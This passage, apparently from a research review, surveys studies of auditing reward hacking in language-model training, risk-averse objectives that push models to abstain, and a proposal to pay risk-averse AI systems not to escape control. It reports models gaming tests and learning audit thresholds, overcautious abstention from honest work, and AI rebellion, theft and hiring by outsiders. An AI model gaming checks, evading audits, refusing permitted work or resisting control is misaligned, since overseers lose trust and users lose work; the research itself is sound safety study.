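GRPO would have prevented an advantage of -28.7. Its division by the group's standard deviation caps a lone penalty, as described earlier, and the size of the cap follows from a short calculation. Suppose one response in a group of K lies D below the group's mean reward. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other K - 1 responses lie above it by D in total. Their squared deviations have the smallest sum when each lies D/(K - 1) above. The squared deviations of the whole group therefore add up to at least

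D² + D²/(K - 1) = D² × K/(K - 1).

The standard deviation σ is the square root of that sum divided by K - 1, so it is at least D√K/(K - 1). The response's advantage is -D/σ, which can't fall below

-(K - 1)/√K.

This gives -3.75 for 16 responses and -2.47 for eight. As the fine grows, the advantage of each other response, including any hack the audit missed, approaches +1/√K.

The cap removes most of the deterrent effect of a large penalty, but it also limits how much a single penalty can distort an update.

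### Which hacks to audit and what to charge

Li and colleagues used this normalisation in their 40-step runs on programming problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model and 16 responses per prompt. A response that passed the quick test earned 3.5, and a well-formed response that failed it earned 0.5. The audit ran the problem's real test suite.

Li and colleagues gave caught hacks a reward of -2.5, which is as far below the 0.5 for other failures as the 3.5 for an uncaught hack is above it. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, a full audit with this penalty turns each hack's positive advantage into an equal negative one. If caught hacks received 0.5 instead, every response in such a group would have the same reward and all advantages would be zero, so the update would neither favour nor discourage the hacks.

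The choice of responses to audit also matters. In a group with k passes, an uncaught hack has the advantage

√((K - 1)(K - k)/(Kk)).

With K = 16, this is 3.75 for the only pass in a group, 1.68 for each pass when four responses pass and 0.56 when twelve do. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when few other responses pass. Li and colleagues audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked a third of all passes. They call this low-pass auditing.

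| Audits, programming problems | Reward for a caught hack | Gamed responses, last ten steps | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 53% | 1 |
| A third of passes, lowest groups first | -2.5 | 0–0.2% | 3 |
| A third of passes, groups in random order | -2.5 | 36–52% | 3 |
| A third of passes, chosen singly at random | -2.5 | 46–56% | 3 |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1–21% | 3 |
| Every pass | -2.5 | 0% | 3 |

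Low-pass auditing ended gaming within about ten steps, while random audits with the same penalty hardly helped. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of low-pass audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups came in random order. Low-pass auditing also used about half as many audits over the whole run, because the audit budget was a share of passes and passes fell once gaming stopped.

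Both parts of the method were necessary. When Li and colleagues audited the eight lowest groups at each step but gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5, the policy still gamed 46% of responses at the end of training, compared with 0.04% when the reward was -2.5.

These successes also extended to responses that would pass an audit. A response passes if it solves the problem, even if it also defines its own test function. With random group order, 84% to 95% of late responses defined their own tests, so the behavior persisted even where it wasn't needed. With low-pass auditing, at most 0.4% did.

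Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, auditing a response whenever their reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from a different model family did. This gave the highest win rate of any partial scheme, 0.731, but used more audits than planned. The audit rate rose from the intended 5% to 8.2% because the two reward models disagreed more as training went on. Per thousand audits, targeting raised the win rate by 0.0026, slightly less than the 0.0028 from random audits at 5%.

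A fixed rule also lets a policy learn the audit threshold. In the targeted runs, 3.7% more responses than expected had scores just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more in a run with random audits. The interval for the difference is -0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Low-pass auditing is harder to evade this way because whether a response is audited depends partly on how many of the other responses pass.

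### More audits or a heavier fine

Li and colleagues varied the budget and the penalty while using low-pass auditing. In the table, the penalty is the reduction in reward when a hack is caught, so a drop from 3.5 to -2.5 is a penalty of 6.

| Share of passes audited | Penalty | Share × penalty | Gamed responses, last ten steps | Runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 40–45% | 2 |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5 | 8%, later 40% | 1 |
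| 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 0.1–0.3% | 2 |
| 33% | 3.75 | 1.2 | Below 2% | 1 |
| 33% | 6 | 2.0 | 0–0.2% | 3 |

At a 10% audit rate, the heavier penalty held gaming to 2% of responses around steps 16 to 20, but gaming rose to 10% by steps 36 to 40. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimiser, the policy was gaming 45% of responses within ten more steps. Doubling the audit rate at the original penalty stopped gaming for the full 40 steps, even though the audited share multiplied by the penalty was lower, at 1.2 instead of 1.5.

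This comparison differs from Wang and colleagues' because the audits here weren't random and only one run used the heavier fine at that budget. But normalisation gives a clear reason for the result. In a fully audited group of hacks and failures, penalties of 3.75 and 15 produce identical advantages. A heavier fine changes the update only in groups that also contain correct answers, while more audits reach more groups.

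Li and colleagues then enlarged the correction after the normalisation instead of before it. At a 10% budget, they multiplied the change an audit made to a group's advantages by 3.1. In the one run they tried, the policy ended up gaming 0.04% of responses, with a third as many audits as at the 33% budget. So rare audits can stop gaming if the extra severity reaches the update.

A heavy penalty also reduced gaming more when audits picked single responses rather than whole groups. The audits covered a random 40% of passes, with a penalty of 15. In the two pairs of runs, gaming over the last ten steps was 39 and 32 percentage points lower with single-response audits than with whole-group audits, although it still reached 14% in one single-response run. For example, in a group with six failures and ten passes, eight of which are hacks, catching one hack gives it an advantage of about -3.5 and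 lowers the advantage of every other pass from 0.75 to 0.55. The penalty therefore makes the uncaught hacks in that group less rewarding too. This effect hardly helps when audits are as rare as 1%, because few groups contain a caught hack.

Before these runs, Li and colleagues added up the advantages each scheme would give to hacks across about 1,000 prompts. A negative total means the first updates push against gaming. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether gaming would stop or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded a prediction in advance. One of the wrong predictions was for the heavy fine at a 10% budget. In the continuation of that run, which they counted separately, they predicted gaming would stay below 10%, but it rose to about 40%. The total describes a single update at the start, so it can't be used to predict what happens after the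 policy has changed.

### Corrections that are right on average

A statistician would handle a partial audit by dividing each correction by the probability of making it. This is inverse-propensity weighting. If a pass earns a, a full audit would give a hack c, and audits cover a share p of passes, then a caught hack receives

a + (c - a)/p.

A hack then earns p × (a + (c - a)/p) + (1 - p) × a = c on average, as it would under a full audit. In the arithmetic puzzle that Li and colleagues used, a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected reward is -0.8, so a full audit lowers a hack's reward by 2. At a 28% audit rate, the penalty rises to about 7.1, and a caught hack receives about -5.9. This follows Becker in making penalties rarer but more severe while keeping the expected penalty at 2.

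The correction works only when the cap does not apply. With normalisation, the 3-billion-parameter policy still gamed 19% of its late responses in a single run. Without normalisation, it gamed less than 1% in each of the three runs, about as little as with low-pass auditing.

On 1,000 new puzzles, however, the policy trained with the correction was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than the policy trained with low-pass auditing, which used about the same number of audits. Some of its answers ran into the length limit, but letting them continue made only 9 of 1,779 correct. The lack of normalisation doesn't explain the gap, because low-pass auditing did even better without normalisation. The two such runs tested on new puzzles beat the correction by 14.0 and 9.4 points.

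A second correction can keep the normalisation, because it works on the advantages directly. It audits a whole group with probability q and then computes

corrected advantage = cheap advantage + (full-audit advantage - cheap advantage)/q.

An unaudited group keeps its advantages from the basic test. In a group of hacks and failures, the reflected penalty would change a hack's advantage from A to -A. At q = 0.28, the hack's advantage is A - 2A/0.28, or about -6.1A, if its group is audited, and A if it isn't. The average is -A, the same as if every group were audited.

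This correction also nearly stopped gaming, with 0.4% to 2.2% of late responses gamed. It lowered accuracy as much as the first one did, by 8.0 to 11.5 points relative to low-pass auditing. With a full audit, accuracy stayed within about two points of low-pass auditing in all three runs. The full audit and the correction have the same expected update from any given batch, so the correction's lower accuracy must come from the randomness of its audits. More frequent audits of groups with few passes, with the correction adjusted to match, recovered 6.8 points in the one run that used them.

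This is better evidence for the noise explanation than the runs by Wang and colleagues, because the two schemes have equal expected updates by construction. In both studies, rare and severe corrections suppressed the gaming but left the policy giving worse answers than frequent corrections did.

The second correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy on the programming problems, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm, because accuracy there barely changed even when the policy gamed half of its responses. In both environments, audits were also reliable and easy enough to run that Li and colleagues could use as many as they liked, and they didn't follow most runs beyond 40 steps.

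### Correcting the direction of the update

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, leave the reward unchanged and add a separate correction to the update. They first prove that audits are necessary. If an automatic test accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones, and training uses only the test's verdicts, the training record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are hacks. As a result, no method that relies only on this record can be guaranteed to reduce gaming without also reducing correct responses. The same limit applies to CVaR and exponential utility, because they reweight the same verdicts.

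Audits provide information about which passing responses are hacks. In parameter space, the direction g raises the chance of passing the test fastest, and the direction h raises the chance of a hack fastest. The simplest correction moves the policy along -h, but this may also make correct responses rarer because they share parameters with hacks. Moya and colleagues instead remove the part of h that lies along g and move the policy along -h′, where h′ is the remainder. This has no immediate effect on the total pass rate, so any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct responses.

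The full update is g - λh′, where λ is the strength of the correction. It reduces gaming at the current policy if

λ|h′|² > h·g.

The left side is how fast the correction makes hacks less likely, and the right side is how fast the ordinary update makes them more likely. In the running example, a fine deters gaming when pL exceeds the gain of 1. The condition here is similar, with λ in place of the fine, but GRPO's normalisation doesn't shrink λ. The guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy can produce. With partial audits, the correction still works if the hacks they catch point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

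In practice, the trainer estimates h by dividing each audited hack's contribution by its audit probability. The estimate is right on average, but at low audit rates it is noisy for the same reason as before, and a single correction can even push the model towards gaming.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The basic test checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the test by copying the hint. Ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct under full audits and 95.2% when a quarter of the accepted responses were audited. These are averages over five runs.

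The result hasn't carried over to a harder task. When Li and colleagues applied the original rule to their arithmetic puzzle, it ruined the policy within one step. After they adapted the rule to their optimiser and ran it with 28% audits, the policy gamed 65% of its responses late in training, compared with 15% without the step that removes the part along g. Li and colleagues point out that the method still rewards hacks at every step, so the correction has to keep outweighing the reward. This was a single run of a modified method that the theorem doesn't cover. The digit task was also unusually favourable, with only one obvious hack and 20 rounds of training.

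### When the auditor also learns

In the studies above, the trainer fixes the audit rate or decides how audits respond to the batch. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train the auditor as well. One language model, the solver, answers a question, and another decides whether to audit the answer. In their simplest model, the solver prefers honest work when

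audit probability × penalty > gain from gaming,

which is the familiar condition for a risk-neutral learner. The auditor earns c for catching a violation, pays f for a false alarm, and pays m for every audit. If a share s of answers is honest, the expected payoff from an audit is

c - m - s(c + f).

The payoff from auditing falls as the solver becomes more honest. When every answer is honest, the payoff is -(m + f), so an auditor that maximizes its reward stops auditing. The solver can then start gaming again.

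In this model, neither side can gain by changing its strategy only when both randomize. The solver is indifferent between gaming and answering honestly when the audit probability equals the gain divided by the penalty, which is 2% for a gain of 1 and a penalty of 50. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the share of gamed answers is (m + f)/(c + f), which is 18% for c = 1 and m = f = 0.1. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 reduces the audit rate to 0.02% but leaves the share of gamed answers at 18%, because that share doesn't depend on the penalty.

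Training may not settle at this point, because each model can keep changing in response to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. A controller chooses from eight sets of rewards, lets both models train for a while, and measures the outcome on separate problems. It tends to reuse the sets that worked well but keeps trying others. The desired outcome is a correct answer that needs no audit, and the worst is a wrong answer that the auditor misses.

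They tested this on programming problems with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could either decline or write a test that it expected the program to fail. With adaptive rewards, the share of problems that received a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended between 59.8% and 62.2% with two fixed sets of rewards and when only the solver was trained.

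Much of this improvement came from declining more often. On 400 newer problems, the solver with adaptive rewards gave a wrong program for 57%, compared with 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but it also solved fewer problems. It mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the original test problems, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

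One of the fixed schemes failed as the model predicts. As the solver improved, audits caught fewer violations, and by the 46th of 80 training rounds the auditor declined to audit 99.7% of the time. Each scheme had only one training run, so the size of the differences between schemes is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard in which a trusted judge reviews a random share of the answers the auditor lets through, and the auditor is penalized for any violation it missed. They haven't tested this, but it would keep the audit rate above zero however honest the solver seemed.

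### What a risk-averse objective might change

All four studies vary the audits, the fines or the correction, but not the risk objective. They don't measure how a learner that maximises CVaR or exponential utility would respond to audits.

In the earlier calculation, rare, severe audits deter more than frequent, mild ones under exponential utility, but the experiments favour frequent, mild audits. Both results can be right, because the calculation assumes a known audit rate and ignores how each fine affects training. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the 2% audits reduced the unbacked share as much as the 5% audits did. However, the 2% audits didn't improve the quality of the answers, and a stronger deterrent wouldn't obviously help with that.

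A risk-sensitive objective could make matters worse. As in the earlier batch example, CVaR at α = 0.05 would multiply a fined response's contribution to the update by up to 20 without reducing its relative error, so this noisy contribution would make up much more of the update. CVaR would also ignore most of the other responses, from which the policy learns to write better answers. Exponential utility keeps them, but a fine of 50 per unit would leave them with very little weight unless β were small.

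In standard GRPO, the effect of risk weighting depends on where the trainer applies it. If the trainer weights the rewards before normalisation, the cap removes most of the effect, as it did with the heavy fines of Li and colleagues. If the trainer weights the advantages afterwards, the effect remains, but so does the noise. On the programming problems, Li and colleagues' multiplier of 3.1 stopped gaming with few audits. On the puzzles, dividing by an audit probability of 0.28 multiplied the corrections by about 3.6 and lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points. A risk weight of 20 would be far larger than either multiplier.

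## Overcaution, false alarms and who can exploit it

In the examples so far, audits penalise only gaming and the learner has to attempt the task. In practice, audits sometimes penalise honest work (a false alarm), and a language model can usually decline a request. When both are possible, a risk level that stops gaming may also stop honest work.

### Fines for honest work

Suppose that abstaining (declining the task) always returns -0.5, and that audits wrongly impose a fine of 50 on 0.2% of honest rollouts. Gaming still returns 1, except in the 1% of cases where an audit catches it. Honest work now averages -0.1, which is still much better than abstaining.

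Under CVaR at α = 0.05, false alarms make up one twenty-fifth of the tail for honest work, so honest work is worth -2. Gaming is worth -9 and abstaining is worth -0.5, so the learner abstains.

For any α of at least 1%, honest work is worth -0.1/α and gaming is worth 1 - 0.5/α.

| Risk level α | Honest work | Gaming | Abstaining | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | -0.1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | Gaming |
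| 0.5 | -0.2 | 0 | -0.5 | Gaming |
| 0.3 | -0.33 | -0.67 | -0.5 | Honest work |
| 0.1 | -1 | -4 | -0.5 | Abstaining |
| 0.05 | -2 | -9 | -0.5 | Abstaining |

Honest work beats abstaining when 0.1/α is less than 0.5, so α must be above 0.2. It beats gaming when -0.1/α is greater than 1 - 0.5/α, so α must be below 0.4. Without false alarms, any α below 0.5 would lead to honest work.

If audits wrongly fine a fraction f of honest rollouts, the two limits on α become 100f, above which honest work beats abstaining, and 0.5 - 50f, below which it beats gaming. The limits meet when f is a third of a percent, and beyond that no α makes honest work the best choice. At f = 0.5%, for example, α would have to be both above 0.5 and below 0.25. The learner instead games when α is above one third and abstains when it is below.

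Exponential utility has the same problem. With false alarms at 0.2%, β has to lie between about 0.033 and 0.054, and at 0.5% no value of β works. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the earlier examples, honest work is worth -2.6 and the learner abstains.

A larger fine doesn't avoid the problem either. For a risk-neutral learner and a fine L, honest work beats gaming when (p - f)L exceeds 1 and beats abstaining when fL is below 0.5. With p = 1% and f = 0.2%, the fine has to be between 125 and 250. No fine meets both conditions unless f is less than a third of p. Auditing more often usually raises p and f by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

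More accurate audits help. Suppose a second check reverses nine in ten false alarms and no correct fines. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.02%, any α between 0.02 and 0.49 leads to honest work, and the CVaR of honest work at α = 0.05 is -0.2. The second check adds little work, because the trainer runs it only on fined rollouts, at most about ten in every thousand.

Accuracy matters more as the policy improves. If a policy games only 1% of its rollouts and the false-alarm rate is 0.2%, about 95% of fines fall on honest work. False alarms outnumber correct fines whenever the policy games less than one rollout in six. A gamed rollout is still five times as likely to be fined as an honest one, so the updates still favour honesty over gaming. But abstaining is never fined, so each false alarm pushes the policy away from honest work and towards abstaining. CVaR at α = 0.05 gives each false alarm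 up to 20 times its normal weight.

### Caution as insurance

Whether abstaining is a mistake depends on what the fine represents. If the audit was wrong, the honest work did no harm, and abstaining gives up 0.4 on average for nothing. But if 0.2% of honest attempts really do damage worth 50, for example by deleting a customer's records, abstaining is like insurance that gives up 0.5 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. People often pay more for insurance than their average loss, and a designer may reasonably accept a similar trade, especially if the customer bears the damage and the company gets the benefit.

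The argument is weaker when losses add up over many rollouts. Abstaining 1,000 times loses 500 for certain, while working honestly 1,000 times loses 100 on average and more than 500 in only about one in 120,000 sets of 1,000. The CVaR of the total for honest work at α = 0.05 is about -270, so even a cautious designer who cares about the total should prefer honest work. But a learner that computes CVaR separately for each rollout abstains every time.

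Under exponential utility, pooling independent rollouts makes no difference. At β = 0.1, a thousand honest rollouts are worth about -2,600, compared with -500 for abstaining.

Some experiments have measured how much useful work a cautious model gives up. In the adaptive-reward experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the solver avoided about six wrong programs for every correct one it gave up by declining. This is a net benefit unless a correct program does more than six times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

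Language models can also become cautious without a risk-sensitive objective. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. Prompting didn't remove this caution, which also affected the models' economic forecasts. A designer who adds CVaR to a model tuned this way may be making an overcautious model more cautious.

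### The hot stove effect

A learner can also become too cautious because of the order in which it sees results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A learner that overestimates an option discovers the error by continuing to choose it, but an underestimate remains because the learner avoids the option. They suggested that this could explain behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk.

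A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. On expectation, a first average of 1 shrinks to 1/6, while a first average of -1 shrinks only to -2/3. Across all learners, the final average is -0.141 instead of 0, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. If the standard deviation is 5, the bias is five times as large.

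Taking sample size into account only partly solves this. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who do so, are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

Tail weighting can make the hot stove effect much stronger. In the audit with the second check, false alarms affect 0.02% of honest rollouts. If we ignore gaming, a learner that knew this rate would prefer honest work to abstaining under either the ordinary average or CVaR at α = 0.05. Suppose instead that the learner has to estimate the value of honest work from its own results and stops as soon as abstaining looks better. If one of its first n rollouts is a false alarm, the average return is -50/n, which is below the -0.5 from abstaining when n is less than 100. The estimated CVaR is -1,000/n once n is at least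 20, which is below -0.5 when n is less than 2,000.

A false alarm is unlikely in the first 100 rollouts but quite common in the first 2,000. If later false alarms are included, about 2% of risk-neutral learners and about 40% of CVaR learners would eventually give up honest work for good. These calculations are for a very simple learner that never retries an option it has rejected.

A policy-gradient learner keeps sampling honest work at some rate, but CVaR can still trap it in abstention. Once the policy abstains in more than 5% of rollouts, the worst 5% consists of abstentions and the occasional fine. Successful honest rollouts return 0, so they fall outside that 5% and don't affect the update. The learner gets information about honest work only from false alarms, and small updates lead it to abstain more. It ends up always abstaining, with a CVaR of -0.5, although always working honestly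 would score -0.2. Greenberg and colleagues found this "blindness to success" in their maze.

Ordinary training settings can also make a learner overcautious. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports that, in a standard model of trial-and-error learning, learners get stuck with the safe option when they give recent results a lot of weight or almost always choose the option that looks best. Giving recent results less weight and exploring more both reduce the effect, but exploring means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse.

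Showing learners the results of options they didn't choose may not remove all of this caution, at least in people. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared how well people adapted when an option became better and when it became worse. Those who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. Those who saw the results of both options picked it 52% and 64% of the time, a smaller gap that can't come from missing information.

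### Influencing a cautious agent

An outsider can make a cautious agent stop working by causing very few false alarms. In the example with the second check, the false-alarm rate would have to rise to 1% before a risk-neutral learner preferred abstaining to honest work. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, a rate of 0.05% is enough, or one false alarm in 2,000 honest rollouts. Under exponential utility at β = 0.1, about one in 2,900 is enough. If the agent relies on reports of how common false alarms are, a misleading report has the same effect.

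Threats work similarly. Suppose someone threatens an agent with a loss and demands payment to prevent it. The table shows the most each kind of agent would pay if it believed the loss had a 0.1% chance of happening without payment.

| Threatened loss | Effect of paying | Risk-neutral | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Exponential utility, β = 0.1 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | Removes the risk | 0.05 | 1 | 1.4 |
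| 500 | Removes the risk | 0.5 | 10 | 431 |
| 500 | Halves the risk | 0.25 | 5 | 6.9 |

CVaR multiplies the payment by 20, whatever the size of the threatened loss. Exponential utility is far more vulnerable to an enormous but implausible threat, which may take no resources to make. Once the threatened loss is large, each further unit of loss adds almost one unit to the payment, just as a large fine counts almost in full.

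The last row illustrates an important limit on extortion. If payment lowers the probability of a very large loss from q to q′, the agent with exponential utility would pay at most about log(q/q′)/β, regardless of the loss's size. At β = 0.1, it would pay at most about 6.9 to halve the risk, even if the threatened loss is 5,000. An agent that doubts whether payment will make much difference is therefore hard to extort. Its developer can encourage that doubt, for example by sending fake threats as tests.

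None of the experiments with CVaR or exponential utility described earlier tested whether an outsider could exploit the learner's caution, so the figures in the table come only from calculations.

In the closest experiment, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could trigger false alarms in the safeguards that block harmful requests to language models, so that a model refused its users' legitimate requests. The attacks worked in a range of settings and were hard to notice. The safeguards didn't use a risk-sensitive objective, though, so the study doesn't show whether CVaR or exponential utility makes such attacks easier.

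Automated cars may create a similar incentive. A pedestrian who knows that a car will brake at the slightest chance of a collision can step in front of it with little fear, and other drivers can cut in. This is inferred from the incentives, not from measurements of how people behave around such cars.

### The case for risk-averse AI

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to be highly risk-averse because that would make them easier to influence. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend, which might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. The essay proposes paying AI systems to cooperate and training them to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that small payments are enough.

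The proposed utility function is the exponential curve from earlier, applied to the system's wealth w in dollars:

u(w) = 1 - exp(-0.01w).

Utility can't rise above 1, so even control of the whole universe is worth barely more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the system gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and believes with 51% probability that its developers would pay a promised amount x. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or the developers break their promise. It cooperates when

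0.51 × (1 - exp(-0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires a promise of about $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would want about 98% of the universe.

The method depends on the system thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may not think so, but expects weaker ones to come first. The less powerful systems could reveal that they have unintended goals or help with safety research in return for payment.

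A system that is risk-averse about its own wealth doesn't have to be overcautious at work. Forethought compares such a system to a hedge fund trader, who may be cautious with personal savings but takes more risk with the fund's money because the bonus rewards it. The developer could likewise structure the system's pay to encourage reasonable risks on a user's behalf.

Too much risk aversion can also lead a system to steal rather than cooperate. Forethought gives the example of a system that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the proposed curve, which has a risk parameter of 0.01, it cooperates. With a parameter above about 0.072, it would steal, because the higher probability would outweigh the larger payment. As with α in the audit example, the designer has to avoid both too little caution and too much.

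Outsiders could also try to hire the system. Forethought argues that they can't simply outbid the developer. If the system thinks an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 from the developer, even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Developers can build trust through public commitments and a record of paying, whereas any offer from an outsider might be a test.

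But an outsider could win with a smaller offer if the system trusted the outsider more than the developer. If the system thought the outsider was 60% likely to pay and the developer 51%, an offer of about $180 would beat the developer's $394. Even if the developer promised an unlimited amount, at the same 51%, the outsider would need to offer only about $190. Whoever a risk-averse system trusts most can therefore hire it cheaply. Forethought gives good reasons to expect this to be the developer, but no experiment has tested it with a system that has something at stake.

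Aversion to disasters is harder to deal with. The proposed curve has no lower limit, so a system that applied it to its goals would turn down a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units. Forethought warns that such a system might refuse useful instructions because they slightly increase the risk of catastrophe. A system concerned only with human welfare might act against people to prevent an outcome it judged worse for them.

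Payment reduces this problem because the system could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad by its own standards. If it expects to receive and spend its pay in at least half of the cases where a catastrophe happens, it would follow instructions that double the risk. At 90%, it would accept a tenfold increase. But when the original risk is tiny, an instruction might increase it a thousandfold, and the system would need to be more than 99.9% sure of its pay. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the sole goal of maximising welfare, and prefers systems that follow instructions within fixed limits.

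### Training language models to be risk-averse

Developers can safely train a model on small gambles, but its risk aversion has to hold when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with hypothetical choices, training Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and then offering it astronomical amounts. Before this training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time.

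| Training method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---:|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked examples of risk-averse choices | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

The results partly generalized across 98 orders of magnitude, and other models showed similar effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk aversion isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. It would give little protection if a system still rebelled in three out of ten such cases.

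High rates of safe choices don't show whether a model has learned the right amount of caution. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested for the right amount directly in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model received a description in its prompt, and another learned to match the first copy's answers without it. They trained the model on open-ended decisions and kept menus of gambles with stated probabilities only for testing.

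The target was the same exponential curve, under which a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. A model that has learned the curve correctly should prefer the coin flip to a certain $37 but not to a certain $39. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

Character training worked well on two Qwen models, even when the researchers changed the question format. The best character-trained version of each chose the intended option in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger, 31-billion-parameter Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. It answered without calculating, so it seems to have learned to avoid gambles rather than weigh them.

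The one consistent side effect of character training was that all four models more strongly preferred immediate rewards to larger later ones. General knowledge scores hardly changed, and the effects on power-seeking were small.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Dhoot and colleagues measured answers to hypothetical questions. Neither study gave the models a real opportunity to rebel or tested whether an outsider could manipulate the trained models.

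### Losing money and losing reward

Forethought's proposal concerns risk aversion in the trained system's choices about gaining or losing money or computing power. The rest of the audit example discusses risk aversion in the training objective, where applying CVaR or exponential utility to training returns changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces.

One of Forethought's training methods makes the difference clear. The algorithm maximises the ordinary average reward, but the trainer also pays the system an amount that depends on the reward. For a task with a single reward r and a system that starts with no money, the payment is

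-100 × log(1 - cr),

where c is a positive constant small enough to keep the logarithm defined. The formula makes the utility of the payment equal to cr, so maximising average reward also maximises the average utility of money.

With c = 0.5, a reward of 0.9 brings a payment of about $60, and a reward of 1.8 brings about $230. The algorithm treats a policy that always earns 0.9 as equal to one that earns 1.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, because their average rewards are the same. In money, this equates a certain $60 with a coin flip for $230, which is worth $115 on average, so the system learns to be risk-averse about money even though it remains risk-neutral about reward.

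This method would not stop gaming in the running example, because gaming still has an average reward of 0.5 and so training favours it over honest work. The system would receive about $69 for each successful hack and lose about $324 for each one an audit caught. Even with its aversion to losing money, the system would value this gamble about as much as a guaranteed $29. Forethought notes that risk aversion about resources and cheating on tasks are compatible in principle, although how training for one affects the other is an open question.

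Aversion to low training reward also does not guarantee caution about resources. Forethought considers paying AI systems in points that developers control, which would cost almost nothing, but rejects the idea because a system could be very cautious about points and still be risk-neutral about something else it cares about, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would have a reason to gamble on seizing resources.
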